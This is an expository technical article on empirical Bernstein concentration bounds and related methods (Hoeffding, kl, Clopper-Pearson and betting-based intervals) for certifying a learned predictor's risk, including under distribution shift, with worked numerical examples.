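# Empirical Bernstein bounds and their use in certifying learned predictors under distribution shift

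## Losses, sample averages and worst-case bounds

An empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance of a sample to limit how far the sample's average can lie from an unknown true average. In machine learning, the unknown average is usually a trained model's error rate, and the sample is a batch of test examples. Older bounds ignore how much the mistakes vary and assume the largest possible variance, which is safe but makes the bounds looser than necessary for a model that is rarely wrong.

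A predictor takes an input x, say a patient's symptoms, and returns a guess at a label y, say the diagnosis. A loss function assigns a number to each guess. The most common choice in classification is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. But some mistakes are worse than others, and the loss should reflect that. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire then has a loss of 3,000,000 and a false alarm a loss of 2,000. The formulas below assume that every loss has been divided by the largest possible loss, so that all losses lie between 0 and 1.

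The risk R of a predictor is its expected loss on a fresh example from a distribution P. Since P is unknown, so is R, but we can compute R_n, the average loss on n examples.

How well R_n estimates R depends on where the examples came from. The nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, copies the label of the most similar example in its training data. On the training data the most similar example is the example itself, so the average loss is zero however bad the classifier is. Estimating R therefore requires held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in building or choosing the predictor. Seldin warns that someone who compares two models on a test set and keeps the better one has used that set for selection, even if it is still called a test set, and the chosen model's average loss on it is no longer an unbiased estimate of its risk.

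Suppose the predictor is fixed first, and 1,000 held-out examples then arrive independently from P. R_n then equals R on average, but in any one sample it can easily be too low. A certificate adds a margin to allow for this. It is an upper bound on R, computed from the data, that fails with probability at most δ if its assumptions hold. The user picks δ, often 0.05. *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (2026) follows the same pattern, with predictors "fixed independently of the calibration data" (another name for held-out data).

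The probability in that definition is over the draw of the sample, because R is a fixed number. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of possible samples lead to a certificate below R, and a person who has one of those samples has no way to tell.

### The variance of an average

Let σ² be the variance of the loss on one example, and r the correlation between the losses on any two examples. The variance of a sum of n losses is the sum of n variances, each σ², plus n(n − 1) covariances, each rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

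Var(R_n) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

For independent losses, r is zero and the variance of the average is σ²/n. The standard deviation is σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Under the zero-one loss, a predictor that is wrong 2% of the time has σ² = 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and its average loss on 1,000 independent examples has a standard deviation of about 0.0044.

Let r be 0.01, a correlation that few people would notice in a scatter plot. The bracket becomes 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, so the thousand examples estimate the average only as precisely as 91 independent ones would. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same factor for repeated attempts at a task, and calls n divided by the bracket the effective number of samples. Collecting more examples with the same correlation hardly helps, because the variance levels off at rσ² and the effective number can never exceed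 1/r, which is 100 here. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives m(1 − r)/(1 − mr) as the number of correlated observations needed to match m independent ones. At r = 0.01, that is 99 observations for m = 50 and 9,801 for m = 99.

Correlation of this sort tends to come in clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) deals with classifiers tested on several texts per person. In that setting, the n in the bracket is the number of texts from each person, and the factor is called the "design effect", a term from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. A design effect of 1.5 widens a confidence interval by about 22%. The problem does not always arise. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a check for it in Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of models, where the variance was almost exactly what it would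 be if the votes were independent.

In the extreme case of dependence, where all n losses are copies of a single fair coin toss, their average is either 0 or 1 and misses the true mean by exactly 1/2, however large n is. Hoeffding's bound, which comes next, still holds under some kinds of dependence, such as the slight negative correlation created by drawing without replacement from a finite pool. From here on, the losses are independent unless stated otherwise.

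### Hoeffding's bound

Chebyshev's inequality gives a certificate from the variance alone. The probability that R_n differs from R by ε or more is at most σ²/(nε²). However, the margin grows like 1/√δ as the allowed failure probability δ shrinks. With bounds built on exponentials, it grows like the square root of ln(1/δ), which is far slower.

The argument goes as follows. For any λ > 0, the average falls short of R by at least ε exactly when exp(λn(R − R_n)) is at least exp(λnε). Markov's inequality caps the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level at its mean divided by that level. Here the mean is the expectation of a product of n factors, one per example, and independence turns it into a product of n expectations. (This is the step that fails for dependent data, so putting an effective sample size into the final formula is a rule of thumb and comes with no guarantee.)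 A lemma of Hoeffding's then caps each expectation at exp(λ²/8) for a loss in [0,1]. The whole bound is exp(n(λ²/8 − λε)), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives Hoeffding's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R_n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039, so a predictor with an observed error rate of 2% gets a certificate of 5.9%. Raising the confidence by cutting δ to 0.001 increases the margin only to 0.059, but shrinking the margin to 0.01 at δ = 0.05 takes nearly 15,000 examples. People still use the bound in this plain form. For example, *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), which certifies sparse autoencoders (tools that break a model's internal activity into a few active features at a time), uses a margin of the same form, multiplied by the width of the interval in which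 the losses can fall.

The margin depends only on the range of the loss, n and δ. It is the same for an accurate predictor and a useless one, so it has to be wide enough for every loss in [0,1], including one that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. That loss has variance 1/4, which is the largest possible. Every point of the interval is within 1/2 of the middle, so the mean squared distance from the middle is at most 1/4, and the variance (the mean squared distance from the mean) is never larger than that. Hoeffding's lemma uses this worst case, and the 8 in the lemma comes from halving 1/4. The proof in the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) requires a bound on the variance of the loss under its own distribution and under certain reweighted versions of it, and the range gives a bound of 1/4 for all of them.

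### Bounds that use the variance

Suppose that an oracle supplied the true σ². A lemma of Bernstein's then replaces λ²/8 in the argument above with λ²σ²/(2(1 − λ/3)), for λ between 0 and 3, and the other steps go through as before. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R_n + √( 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ) / (3n)

Seldin calls this formula Bernstein's inequality, and Maurer and Pontil (2009) derive it from Bennett's inequality in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. It is called the oracle Bernstein bound here because it contains the true variance. Bennett's original form is slightly sharper but harder to compute. Sergei Bernstein published his inequalities in the 1920s and 1930s, George Bennett in 1962 and Wassily Hoeffding in 1963.

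The first term of the oracle bound is 2σ times Hoeffding's margin. At σ = 1/2 the two are equal, so the second term makes the oracle bound slightly worse than Hoeffding's. For the predictor with a true error rate of 2%, σ is 0.14 and the margin on 1,000 examples drops from 0.039 to 0.012. A margin of 0.01 for this predictor takes about 1,370 examples instead of 15,000. For the zero-one loss with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the oracle bound is tighter than Hoeffding's whenever the error rate is below about 39%. If the loss never varies, the first term is zero and the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

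The difference also matters when choosing between predictors. Hoeffding's bound puts the same margin on all of them, which Maurer and Pontil describe as a "uniformly blurred" view. Someone who knew the variances could see that two predictors with the same average loss have quite different uncertainty.

### Sub-Gaussian losses

Hoeffding's argument never used the range of the loss directly. It used the cap on the exponential expectation, and one can take that cap as the assumption instead. A loss ℓ with mean R is sub-Gaussian with proxy s if, for every real number λ,

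E[ exp(λ(ℓ − R)) ] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2)

The right-hand side is what a normal variable with standard deviation s would give. The loss therefore exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/(2s²)), and the margin for an average of n independent losses is s√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). Every loss in [0,1] has proxy s = 1/2 by Hoeffding's lemma, and substituting this into the margin recovers Hoeffding's bound.

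According to *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019), the variance σ² is never larger than the smallest valid proxy s², and for most of the standard bounded distributions the two are equal only when the distribution is symmetric. A good classifier's losses are very asymmetric, mostly zeros with an occasional one, so even the best proxy overstates their spread. This overstatement matters more once losses have no fixed range.

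### When the predictor moves to a new distribution

Everything so far assumes that the held-out calibration data come from the distribution on which the predictor will be used, but often they do not. The source, P, is the distribution that produced the calibration data, and the target, Q, is the one where the predictor will be used. If Q can differ from P in any way, data from P give no information about the risk under Q, so theoretical results usually assume a limit on the difference.

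Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ demographically, although the same symptoms indicate the same disease everywhere. Under label shift, as described in *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), the frequencies of the labels change while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. An example would be a disease that becomes more common without changing its symptoms.

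Which shift assumption is reasonable depends on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that label shift makes no sense in weather forecasting, because today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain.

The likelihood ratio v describes how much more probable a data point is under Q than under P. It depends only on the input under covariate shift and only on the label under label shift, where it equals the label's frequency under Q divided by its frequency under P. For example, if 1% of source patients and 5% of target patients are ill, v is 5 for the ill and about 0.96 for the healthy. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) studies how to estimate these label ratios. As long as P covers everything that can occur under Q, the average of v times the loss under P equals the risk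 under Q, so one can estimate the target risk from source data by weighting each loss by v.

Weighting greatly loosens bounds that use only the range of the losses. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source population and about 1% of the target, with no other change. The ratio v is about 21 inside the subgroup and 0.99 outside it. A weighted loss can therefore be as large as 21, and Hoeffding's margin on 1,000 examples grows from 0.039 to 0.81, which is useless for a risk between 0 and 1. But the variance of v under P is only 0.2, because large weights are rare.

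### The missing variance

The oracle Bernstein bound requires the variance σ², which depends on the same unknown distribution as the risk R. For the zero-one loss, σ² = R(1 − R), so knowing the variance would narrow the risk to at most two values.

The obvious remedy is to use the sample variance, but this takes some care, as the fire alarm shows. Suppose the alarm gives a false alarm in one case out of 100 and misses a fire in one case out of 100,000, so that its risk is 50 kroner per case. On 1,000 test cases with δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is about 116,000 kroner. The oracle Bernstein bound, which uses the true standard deviation of the loss, reduces the margin to about 3,700 kroner. That standard deviation is about 9,500 kroner, and nearly all of it comes from the missed fires. But 99 out of 100 such test sets contain no missed fire, and in those the sample standard deviation is around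 200 kroner. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance, so it has to include a term for the chance that this variance is too low.

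## The empirical Bernstein inequality, step by step

For losses between 0 and 1, the standard empirical Bernstein bound is the one that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009. With probability at least 1 − δ over n independent losses,

R ≤ R_n + √( 2V_n ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here V_n is the sample variance, the sum of the squared distances of the losses from R_n divided by n − 1. The proof uses an equivalent formula, which sums (ℓ_i − ℓ_j)² over all pairs with i < j and divides by n(n − 1). The user can compute every term on the right-hand side.

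The first term of the margin is the oracle's with V_n in place of σ² and ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The last term is more than eight times the oracle's at δ = 0.05, and most of it allows for the sample variance being too low. In the fire alarm example, suppose the 1,000 test cases contain ten false alarms and no missed fire. The average loss is 20 kroner, and the first term adds only 17 because the sample standard deviation is about 200. The last term is proportional to the largest possible loss and adds about 25,800 kroner. The resulting certificate of 25,900 is far above the true risk of 50, but still much tighter than Hoeffding's 116,000.

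Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007) proved an earlier bound of this kind in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, which studies how a gambler can find the best of several slot machines with unknown payoffs without wasting many plays on the others. They showed that the average of n payoffs in [0,1] lies within √(2Vx/n) + 3x/n of its true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, where x = ln(3/δ) and V is the variance of the sample with divisor n. Audibert (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, explains that the logarithm contains a 3 because such a two-sided bound can fail in three ways: the average can be too high, the average can be too low, or the variance estimate can be too low. A certificate only has to guard against two of these, so the bound above uses ln(2/δ). Maurer and Pontil gave a new proof and reduced the constant in the second term from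 3 to 7/3.

The gambler plays whichever machine has the highest average payoff plus margin. Suppose payoffs lie in [0,1] and one machine's mean payoff is Δ below the best machine's. An older strategy that used only the range guaranteed that the gambler would lose at most about (8/Δ) ln n over n plays by choosing this machine instead of the best one. Audibert and colleagues included the variance σ² in the margin and got a bound of 10(σ²/Δ + 2) ln n. If Δ is 0.01 and σ is 0.1, the guarantee improves from 800 ln n to 30 ln n. If Δ is 0.5, it gets slightly worse, from 16 ln n to about 20 ln n, because the range term now dominates. The same trade-off appears in certificates.

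The bound came slightly before its name, which Maurer and Pontil took from *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*. In that paper, Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert used these bounds to decide when a sampling procedure has collected enough data.

### How far the sample variance can fall short

The oracle Bernstein bound already covers the error in R_n. What remains is to limit how far V_n can lie below σ².

An exercise in Seldin's book gives a simple way to do this, using pairs of examples. Half the squared difference between the two losses in a pair has mean σ², so averaging over the n/2 pairs gives an estimate of the variance, and Hoeffding's bound applies to that average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true variance exceeds the estimate by at most √(ln(1/δ)/n). But the Bernstein bound needs σ, and the square root of a small number is larger than the number itself. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05,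 even if every loss in the sample is identical, the bound still allows a standard deviation of 0.23. This adds a term to the final bound that shrinks as n^(−3/4), more slowly than the 1/n of the oracle's last term.

Applying Hoeffding's bound to the squared differences again assumes the worst case. But if σ² is small, large squared differences are rare, and V_n cannot fluctuate much. Maurer and Pontil make this precise by showing that nV_n is self-bounding, which means its size limits how much it can change when one example changes.

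Replace one loss ℓ_k by any other value in [0,1]. The quantity nV_n then falls by at most

d_k = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ_j (ℓ_k − ℓ_j)²

which is the mean squared distance from ℓ_k to the other losses. This is at most 1. Maurer and Pontil also show that the squares of these possible falls have a small total:

Σ_k d_k² ≤ (n/(n − 1)) × nV_n

So when the sample variance is small, few of the examples can be holding it up. A theorem that Maurer had published in 2006 converts the two facts into a bound on the probability of a shortfall. For any s > 0,

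P( σ² − V_n > s ) ≤ exp( −(n − 1)s² / (2σ²) )

The σ² in the denominator, which the pairing argument lacked, means that a shortfall of a given size is less likely when the true variance is smaller.

Since d_k is at most 1, d_k² is at most d_k. The d_k add up to 2nV_n, so the sum of the d_k² is at most 2nV_n. This crude bound has a factor of 2 where Maurer and Pontil have n/(n − 1), and using it would raise the final constant from 7/3 to about 3.2. To replace the 2 with n/(n − 1), they prove a lemma about two independent, identically distributed losses X and Y. After a computation they call "rather tedious", the proof reduces to showing that (1 − (X − Y)²)(X − Y)² is never negative, which holds because two losses in [0,1] differ by at most 1.

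Audibert uses the same lemma in a form that is easier to interpret. The fourth central moment of a loss is at most σ²(1 − 3σ²), with equality for zero-one losses. The loss's squared distance from its mean, which a variance estimate averages, therefore has variance at most σ²(1 − 4σ²).

For other losses this can be a large overestimate. Suppose a loss is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Its squared distance from the mean is always 0.01, so the variance of that squared distance is zero, but the lemma only guarantees that it is below 0.0096. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) make this criticism in general in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*. They regard Maurer and Pontil's result as the sharpest earlier bound on a standard deviation, but loose for this reason. Their own bounds use the data to estimate the variance of the squared distances.

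The last step goes from the variance to the standard deviation. Set the probability above equal to δ and solve for s. With probability at least 1 − δ,

σ² − 2gσ ≤ V_n, where g = √( ln(1/δ) / (2(n − 1)) )

Adding g² to both sides makes the left-hand side (σ − g)². So σ is at most g + √(V_n + g²), and since the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots,

σ ≤ √V_n + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1) )

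With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.077, a third of the value from the pairing argument for a sample without variation.

### Where the constants come from

The certificate can now fail in two ways. The average loss can be too far below R for its true variance, or the sample variance can be too far below σ². Maurer and Pontil allow each of these a probability of δ/2, so that the total is at most δ. Write L for ln(2/δ). If neither failure occurs, the oracle Bernstein bound gives

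R ≤ R_n + σ√(2L/n) + L/(3n)

and σ is at most √V_n + √(2L/(n − 1)). Substituting this for σ produces the term √(2V_nL/n) and a second term, √(2L/(n − 1)) × √(2L/n), which is slightly less than 2L/(n − 1). The L/(3n) that was there already is slightly less than L/(3(n − 1)). Together the two small terms come to at most 7L/(3(n − 1)).

The constant 7/3 is therefore the sum of 1/3 from Bernstein's lemma and 2 from the uncertainty about the variance. The 2 under the square root was already in the oracle bound, and the 2 in ln(2/δ) comes from splitting δ in half. The n − 1 is there mostly to keep the formula tidy. Seldin reports that Gao and Zhou (2013) replaced it with n for samples of five or more, which at n = 1,000 changes the margin in the fifth decimal place.

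An even split of δ is convenient but not the best choice in large samples. At δ = 0.05 it makes the leading width (the part that shrinks as 1/√n) about 11% larger than the oracle's, however large n is. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas point out that a more careful split removes this excess in the limit. For example, allowing 0.045 for the average and 0.005 for the variance would reduce the leading width by 8% at n = 1,000 and raise the last term from 0.0086 to 0.0091. Intervals built from betting arguments are tighter still.

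The sample variance is also unlikely to be so high that it makes the certificate needlessly loose. Maurer and Pontil also prove the reverse bound, that √V_n exceeds σ by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) with probability at most δ. The computed margin is therefore very likely to be below σ√(2L/n) + 13L/(3(n − 1)). Apart from the logarithm, not knowing the variance adds only a term of order 1/n.

The proof requires independent losses in [0,1], but they need not be identically distributed. For example, if a test set consists of 500 patients from each of two hospitals, the certificate gives an upper bound on the average of the two hospitals' risks. V_n tends to be larger than necessary here because it also reflects the difference between the hospitals' average losses, so the bound is loose but still valid.

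### When Hoeffding's bound is tighter

Hoeffding's margin at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 was 0.039. The empirical Bernstein margin is 0.017 when the sample standard deviation is 0.1, with half of that coming from the last term, and 0.052 when the standard deviation is 0.5. The two bounds are equal at a standard deviation of about 0.35, which for zero-one losses corresponds to an observed error rate of 14%. The oracle bound was tighter than Hoeffding's for error rates up to 39%, so having to estimate the variance removes that advantage for predictors with error rates between 14% and 39%.

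For a predictor that makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 examples, the empirical Bernstein certificate is 4.1%, compared with 5.9% from Hoeffding's bound and 3.2% from the oracle. Reducing the margin to 0.01 at this error rate takes about 2,900 examples, roughly twice as many as the oracle requires and a fifth as many as Hoeffding's bound requires.

The break-even point depends heavily on the sample size. The following table gives break-even values for δ = 0.05. The empirical Bernstein bound is tighter when the sample standard deviation (or, for zero-one losses, the error rate) is below the break-even value.

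| Examples | Hoeffding margin | Empirical Bernstein margin if V_n = 0 | Break-even standard deviation | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.13 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.0086 | 0.35 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.00086 | 0.42 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 0.0039 | 0.000086 | 0.44 | 26% |

With 100 examples, the empirical Bernstein bound is tighter than Hoeffding's only if the predictor makes at most one mistake. With fewer than 52, Hoeffding's bound is tighter even when the sample variance is zero, and with fewer than ten, the empirical Bernstein margin is above 1, so the bound gives no information. As the sample grows, the break-even standard deviation approaches about 0.45 rather than 0.5 because of the ln(2/δ) factor.

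The lower of the two certificates can fail with probability up to 2δ, because each fails with probability up to δ. Someone who expects a low error rate can avoid this by committing to the empirical Bernstein bound before looking at the data. Audibert has a neater solution, which lets the user take the lower of the empirical Bernstein certificate and a Hoeffding certificate with ln(2/δ) in it. This works because the Hoeffding margin and the oracle Bernstein margin are both fixed numbers, even though the second is unknown, so a single allowance of δ/2 for the average covers whichever is smaller. At n = 1,000, this Hoeffding margin is 0.043, so the result is 0.004 looser than the original Hoeffding certificate when the variance turns out to be large, and no looser than the empirical Bernstein certificate when it is small.

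### Why the sample variance needs a correction

Putting V_n directly into the oracle formula does little harm when the sample contains many mistakes, but it causes problems when mistakes are rare.

A predictor with a true error rate of 0.0025 has a 0.9975^1000, or about 8%, chance of making no mistakes on 1,000 test examples. In such a sample R_n and V_n are both zero, and the oracle formula reduces to its last term, ln(1/δ)/(3n), which is 0.001 at δ = 0.05. The certificate is then lower than the true risk. This happens about 8% of the time, but the user asked for at most 5%.

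A somewhat larger last term does not solve the problem. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, combines the sample variance with ln(1/δ) and a last term of 2 ln(1/δ)/(3n), twice the oracle's. For 1,000 examples without a mistake this gives 0.002, which is below 0.0025, so the bound still fails 8% of the time at that error rate. It fails more often when the error rate is just above 0.002, where about 13.5% of samples contain no mistakes. With the plain oracle formula, the worst error rate is just above 0.001, where the failure probability is 37%.

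Suppose a formula certifies an error rate of at most c ln(1/δ)/n, for some constant c, when a sample of size n contains no mistakes. If the true error rate is just above this bound, the probability of a sample without mistakes is about δ^c, which is more than δ whenever c is less than 1. This approximation does not depend on n, so more data does not help. Asking for more confidence increases the ratio of the failure probability to δ. With c = 2/3 and δ = 0.001, the failure probability can reach 1%, ten times what the user allowed. Any valid formula of this type for zero-one losses must therefore have c of at least 1, up to a correction that vanishes in large samples.

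Gorriz says that the constants depend on which inequality one adopts, and calls the chosen version "empirical-Bernstein-style". The paper is mainly about whether cross-validation or training error is the better starting point for a risk bound in small samples, but the constants affect the reported numbers. In the easiest simulated problem, with 200 data points, the average upper limit is 0.010, which is what the formula gives when there are no mistakes. For a fixed classifier that makes no mistakes on 200 independent test points, no valid method can give an upper limit below 0.015, and Maurer and Pontil's bound gives 0.043.

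The simulations could hardly have exposed the problem. The true error rate in that easy case was about 0.0003, so even a limit a third too low was far above it. In a harder problem with an error rate of about 22%, the limit under cross-validation was above the true risk in only 93.3% of the repetitions, short of the intended 95%. But samples without mistakes do not occur at that error rate, and there were at most 60 repetitions, too few to distinguish 93% from 95%.

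### Zero-one losses and exact binomial limits

The 0.015 comes from a much older method, which Clopper and Pearson described in 1934. If the losses are all 0 or 1, the number of mistakes in n independent examples has a binomial distribution whose only unknown is the error rate. The upper limit is the largest error rate that gives a probability of at least δ of making no more mistakes than were observed. When no mistakes are observed, this limit is 1 − δ^(1/n), which is about ln(1/δ)/n.

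With no mistakes in 1,000 examples, the exact limit is 0.3% and the empirical Bernstein certificate is 0.86%. With 20 mistakes, they are 2.9% and 4.1%. In the second case, the exact limit is also lower than the oracle Bernstein bound of 3.2%, even though the oracle bound uses the true variance.

For zero-one losses, the sample variance V_n equals R_n(1 − R_n) × n/(n − 1), so it adds no information beyond the error rate R_n. An empirical Bernstein bound still uses half of δ to cover the error in V_n, as if it were a separate measurement. The binomial limit is the better choice for certifying the error rate of one fixed classifier on independent test data.

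It is less obvious what to do when a loss can take values in between. Seldin recommends the kl inequality, which comes close to the exact limit for zero-one losses and also holds for any other losses in [0,1]. It uses a measure of how different two error rates q and p are,

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With probability at least 1 − δ, a true risk R above R_n satisfies kl(R_n‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. The largest R that satisfies this inequality is an upper bound on the true risk, and a computer can find it quickly. The bound is 3.3% for 20 mistakes in 1,000, and it equals the exact limit when there are no mistakes. It is never looser than Hoeffding's bound.

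However, the kl inequality bounds every loss as if it were a zero-one loss with the same mean, which has the largest variance of any loss in [0,1] with that mean. In Seldin's extreme example, the loss always equals 1/2, so the sample average always equals the true mean. At n = 1,000, the kl margin is still 0.039, practically the same as Hoeffding's, while the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.0086.

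Less extreme cases follow the same pattern. Suppose a model predicts probabilities, and the loss is the distance between the predicted probability and the truth. If the loss has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 over 1,000 examples, the kl margin is 0.032 and the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.017. A zero-one loss with the same average would have a standard deviation of 0.4 and an empirical Bernstein margin of 0.043. So the observed variance is most useful when the losses are graded and close together.

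The fire alarm is in between, since its loss takes only three values. For such cases, Wu and colleagues (2024) devised the split-kl inequality, which Seldin describes in his book. It splits the loss into zero-one parts and applies the kl inequality to each. For the alarm, the first part is 1 for any error and is weighted by 2,000 kroner, and the second is 1 for a missed fire and is weighted by a further 2,998,000. Each part gets half of δ. With ten false alarms and no missed fire in 1,000 cases, the first part contributes about 40 kroner to the bound and the second about 11,000. The total is less than half of the 25,900 from the empirical Bernstein bound. Nearly all of it comes from the second part, because 1,000 cases without a missed fire cannot rule out that the alarm misses a fire in one of every 300 cases.

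## Tighter intervals from betting arguments

A story about a gambler leads to the exact binomial limit by another route, and this route also works for graded losses. Suppose someone claims that a predictor's risk is m, and a gambler believes it is lower. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each test example before seeing it. If the bet has size λ_i, the loss ℓ_i multiplies the wealth by

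1 + λ_i(m − ℓ_i)

A loss below m increases the wealth and a loss above m reduces it. The gambler may use only the earlier losses to choose λ_i. The wealth never falls below zero if λ_i stays between 0 and 1/(1 − m).

If the risk is m, each factor has mean 1, so no strategy has an expected profit. If the risk is higher than m, the gambler expects to lose money. In both cases the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale, which means that it never goes below zero and that its expected next value, given everything so far, is at most its present value.

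A gambler who starts such a game with wealth 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. This follows from Ville's inequality, from Jean Ville's 1939 thesis, which gives the same bound for any nonnegative supermartingale starting at 1. To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting once the wealth reaches 1/δ. The expected wealth after n examples is still at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of having reached 1/δ by then is at most δ, for every n.

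In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) play this game for every m at once. They exclude each m against which the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ, or 20 at δ = 0.05, and the remaining values form the confidence set. The certificate is the largest remaining m. It can lie below R only if the gambler's wealth reached 1/δ in the game with m = R, which happens with probability at most δ.

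The bets determine how tight the certificate is. A gambler who stakes everything on a correct prediction uses λ = 1/(1 − m). Each correct prediction then multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m), and the first mistake reduces it to zero. After n correct predictions, the wealth reaches 1/δ for every m of at least 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the exact binomial limit for a sample without mistakes. A gambler who stakes less keeps some wealth after a mistake. For example, suppose the gambler chooses bets suited to an error rate of 2% (λ is about 0.4 when m is 3.3%). Then 20 mistakes in 1,000 examples give a certificate of 3.3%, the same as the kl inequality gives.

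These arguments require only that the expected value of each loss, given the earlier ones, is R. The losses need not be independent, so the spread of the next loss may depend on what came before. This does not help with clustered test sets, because if a mistake on one of a person's texts makes a mistake on the next more likely, the expected loss on the next text depends on the earlier ones.

### The modern empirical Bernstein interval

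To get a formula from the game, we need a simpler expression that is never larger than the gambler's wealth. An inequality of Fan and colleagues provides one. For any λ from 0 up to but not including 1, and any y of at least −1,

exp( λy − ψ(λ)y² ) ≤ 1 + λy, where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

For small λ, ψ(λ) is close to λ²/2. When y = m − ℓ_i, the right-hand side is the gambler's factor. The left-hand side looks like the expression in Bernstein's argument, but with the observed squared distance y² in place of the unknown variance.

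However, m now appears in every squared term, which gets in the way of a closed formula. Howard and colleagues (2021) solved this by measuring the squared distance from a prediction p_i, made before the loss ℓ_i arrives. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, use the same step for a variant of the inequality, and it is short. Let d = R − p_i be the error of the prediction. Fan's inequality with y = p_i − ℓ_i has a right-hand side with mean 1 − λd. Multiplying both sides by exp(λd) gives

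E[ exp( λ(R − ℓ_i) − ψ(λ)(ℓ_i − p_i)² ) ] ≤ (1 − λd) exp(λd) ≤ 1

The last step holds because 1 − x ≤ exp(−x). A bad prediction therefore makes the game less favourable to the gambler but cannot invalidate the certificate.

The product of these exponentials over the sample is a nonnegative supermartingale. Applying Ville's inequality and solving for R gives the closed form of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. With probability at least 1 − δ,

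R ≤ [ Σ λ_iℓ_i + ln(1/δ) + Σ ψ(λ_i)(ℓ_i − p_i)² ] / Σ λ_i

For a two-sided interval, they subtract the same margin on the other side and replace ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ).

It remains to choose the bets. If λ is constant and small, the margin is roughly ln(1/δ)/(nλ) + σ²λ/2. Large bets reduce the first term and increase the second, and the best compromise is

λ = √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (nσ²) )

At this value the margin is σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), the first term of the oracle Bernstein bound. Since σ² is unknown, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas estimate it before each bet from the losses so far, starting from the worst case of 1/4. They also cap the bets at 1/2 or 3/4. The prediction p_i is a running average that starts at 1/2.

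In a betting argument, a wrong variance estimate only makes the bet badly sized, which can widen the interval but doesn't invalidate it. All of the failure probability δ can therefore be used to bound the mean, whereas Maurer and Pontil's bound uses half of it to bound the variance.

For 20 mistakes in 1,000 examples at δ = 0.05, bets of 1/2 and predictions near 2% give a certificate of about 3.4%, compared with 4.1% from Maurer and Pontil's bound and 3.2% from the oracle. For a graded loss with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, betting reduces the margin from Maurer and Pontil's 0.017 to about 0.0099, close to the oracle's 0.0087.

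The result depends on the order of the examples because the bets do. If the losses are independent, one can shuffle the data many times and average the resulting wealth. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that this neither helped nor hurt.

### Hedged bets

Replacing the gambler's wealth with exponentials understates it, so the hedged interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas keeps the original factors. The gambler divides the starting wealth between two accounts, using one to bet that the mean is above m and the other to bet that it is below. The interval contains every m for which neither account has reached the threshold. With an even split, an account reaches the threshold when it has grown by a factor of 2/δ. The bets follow the same formula as before, with caps that depend on m.

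The hedged interval has no closed form, so a computer has to search for its two endpoints. But it need not be symmetric around the average, which helps when losses are skewed. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the closed-form interval was clearly narrower than Maurer and Pontil's. The hedged interval was narrower still for skewed data with a small variance, and about as wide as the others for fair coin tosses.

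*Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) checked this on up to 10,000 draws from a skewed distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.07. The hedged intervals were narrower than the closed-form ones up to about 3,000 draws, and similar in width afterwards. This is expected, because the exponentials lose little tightness when bets are small, and bets shrink as the sample grows.

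### How wide the interval is in large samples

The leading width is a multiple of σ/√n. The table gives the multiple for a one-sided certificate at a sample size fixed in advance.

| Method | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Maurer and Pontil | 2.716 | 3.899 |
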